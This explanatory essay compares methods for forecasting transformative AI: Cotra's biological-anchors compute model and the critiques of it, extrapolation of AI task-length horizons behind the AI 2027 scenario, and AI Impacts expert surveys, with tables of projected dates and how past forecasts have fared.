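In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shifted the forecast to the date when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she used this date as a proxy for when such AI would arrive. The method became known as biological anchors because it uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much training compute is required.

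Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based her main estimates on this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵃ

F is the computation the model performs in the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the networks of 2020 were less efficient. P is the number of parameters, about 3×10¹⁴. K × Pᵃ is the number of training examples the model needs, where K and a come from scaling laws.

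H, the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but it might take months to find out whether a research plan was good. If a model needs 10¹⁴ examples, a horizon of 100 seconds gives 10³² FLOP, and a horizon of 10⁷ seconds (almost four months) gives 10³⁷. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

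She divided the horizons into three groups and added three other anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the typical requirement for each and the weight she gave it. The last two columns extrapolate from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 at two constant growth rates.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
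| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. Her figure for a human lifetime is about 10,000 times the product of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 32 years, partly because human-designed machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time.

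She then forecast what developers could afford. She expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median of about 2050 is later than most of the dates in the 3.6× column because she expected both the fall in prices and the growth in spending to level off eventually.

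In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at 15%, mainly because she had lowered her requirements for the model. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. That work might not require learning new skills as efficiently as people do, so a shorter horizon could suffice.

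### Objections to biological anchors, and the record since

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought a forecast based on matching the brain's operations was hardly more informative, because a machine would use computation differently. He also expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s, which would make a calculation based on 2020 methods irrelevant.

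Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, replied that the method was most useful for setting a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. Training one huge model by brute force is an unusually wasteful way to get it, so the limit is the date when such training becomes affordable. Yudkowsky's objections were mostly reasons to expect AI sooner, which is consistent with that limit. Karnofsky's reply supports the claim that transformative AI is likely this century, but not the use of 2050 as a best guess, which is how many readers treated it.

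*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's largest error was underestimating gains in algorithmic efficiency, rather than anything in the brain figures or the spending. Cotra expected better methods to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, but efficiency tripled each year. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while estimates from Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold.

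Cotra had based that forecast mainly on one study of how quickly the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell each year. Progress on such an old, easy task was much slower than progress at the frontier. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early and argued that a seemingly elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had treated growth rates as fixed, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

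The table shows that the faster growth rate moves the date for the most heavily weighted anchor from 2041 to 2031. Alexander reports that a related model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures, and he thinks this supports the method. But 2030 has not arrived, and although the corrected model agrees with what other forecasters now believe, they could all be wrong.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands, because the hard part is estimating the computation required, which Cotra got seriously wrong. The claim about Cotra goes too far, since nobody yet knows the right amount. The new approach Yudkowsky expected has not replaced deep learning, but he was right to expect dates earlier than 2050.

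Only the lowest anchor can be tested so far. At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025, and the measurable effects on the economy have been small. Either the human-lifetime anchor is too low, or the models are capable enough and adoption has been slow. Cotra's method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that once a model is affordable to train, it will soon be trained, useful and widely used. The method would fail more clearly if effective compute passed 10³⁷ FLOP in the mid-2030s and AI still could not do most research work.

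### Extrapolating the length of tasks

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, relied more on what models can do. By March 2027 in the scenario, an AI company has a system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. One of the forecasts behind that date extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length such a system would need, then added time for the differences between benchmark tasks and real work.

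The basic calculation is short:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Alexander reports that his colleagues thought AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. One month of work is about 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours in May 2026, so reaching one month would take log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 443 days, until July 2027.

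This date assumes that succeeding half the time is enough. The next table repeats the calculation for higher success rates. The last two rows show the 99% horizon calculated from the 50% horizon, first assuming a constant failure rate and then a falling one.

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | One month, doubling every 131 days | One month, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
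| 80% | 4 hours | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99%, constant failure rate | 14 minutes | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 99%, falling failure rate | 50 seconds | Early 2031 | Early 2034 |

The dates span almost seven years, although the model and target are the same in every row. In OpenAI's records of its researchers' own tasks, the 50% horizon was about two and a half hours in October 2026. From that starting point, the faster trend reaches one month in late 2028.

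*AI 2027* also gave substantial weight to growth that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Its reasoning was that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. But if the first doubling takes 131 days, all the later ones together take less than 1,200 days, so the horizon becomes infinite before 2030 whatever its starting length. Even the bottom row's 50 seconds would grow to a month by early 2029. Such a forecast depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on what today's models can do.

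The forecasters' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in about March 2028. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its first model had. In the spring of 2026, the project's members moved their dates earlier.

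The original forecast of March 2027 now looks unlikely, because OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in the autumn of 2026. A miss of a year or two would be small compared with the errors of earlier forecasts. The forecast would be more seriously wrong if models reached a one-month horizon on METR's tasks but AI companies still needed people for most of their research, because that would mean progress on clean, checkable tasks was the wrong thing to extrapolate.

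### Asking the experts

A survey doesn't require choosing one quantity, because each respondent can weigh all the evidence. AI Impacts has run the largest ones, polling researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked about two milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

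| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation as soon as they can do every task. But the researchers surveyed placed the occupation milestone 69 to 104 years later. The survey told them to consider only what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. Perhaps they thought of "every task" as a list of separate problems, but "every occupation" made them picture a surgeon or a shop assistant and everything such a person handles in a day. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have encouraged them to picture people at work.

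The forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2047 depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Experts' answers also shift with the news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

Narrower predictions are easier to grade. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones. The surveyed researchers had expected AI to match people at telephone banking by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. According to the essay, AI had done neither when it was written. Current models can surely translate that well, so the second forecast was at worst a few years early. These errors are modest, but they concern tasks with a fairly clear standard of success, so they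 are weak evidence of how well the same people can predict the automation of every job.

Other surveys cover how much people will use AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of experts repeatedly, and their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. This is much less dramatic than the forecasts based on time horizons, but both could be right, because AI companies can improve their systems much faster than the typical office adopts them.

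In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that, within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects adoption to take longer than four years, so superhuman AI would probably arrive while many firms were still adopting its predecessor. If AI took over most office work within a year or two of becoming able to do it, he would be wrong about adoption but could still be right about capability.
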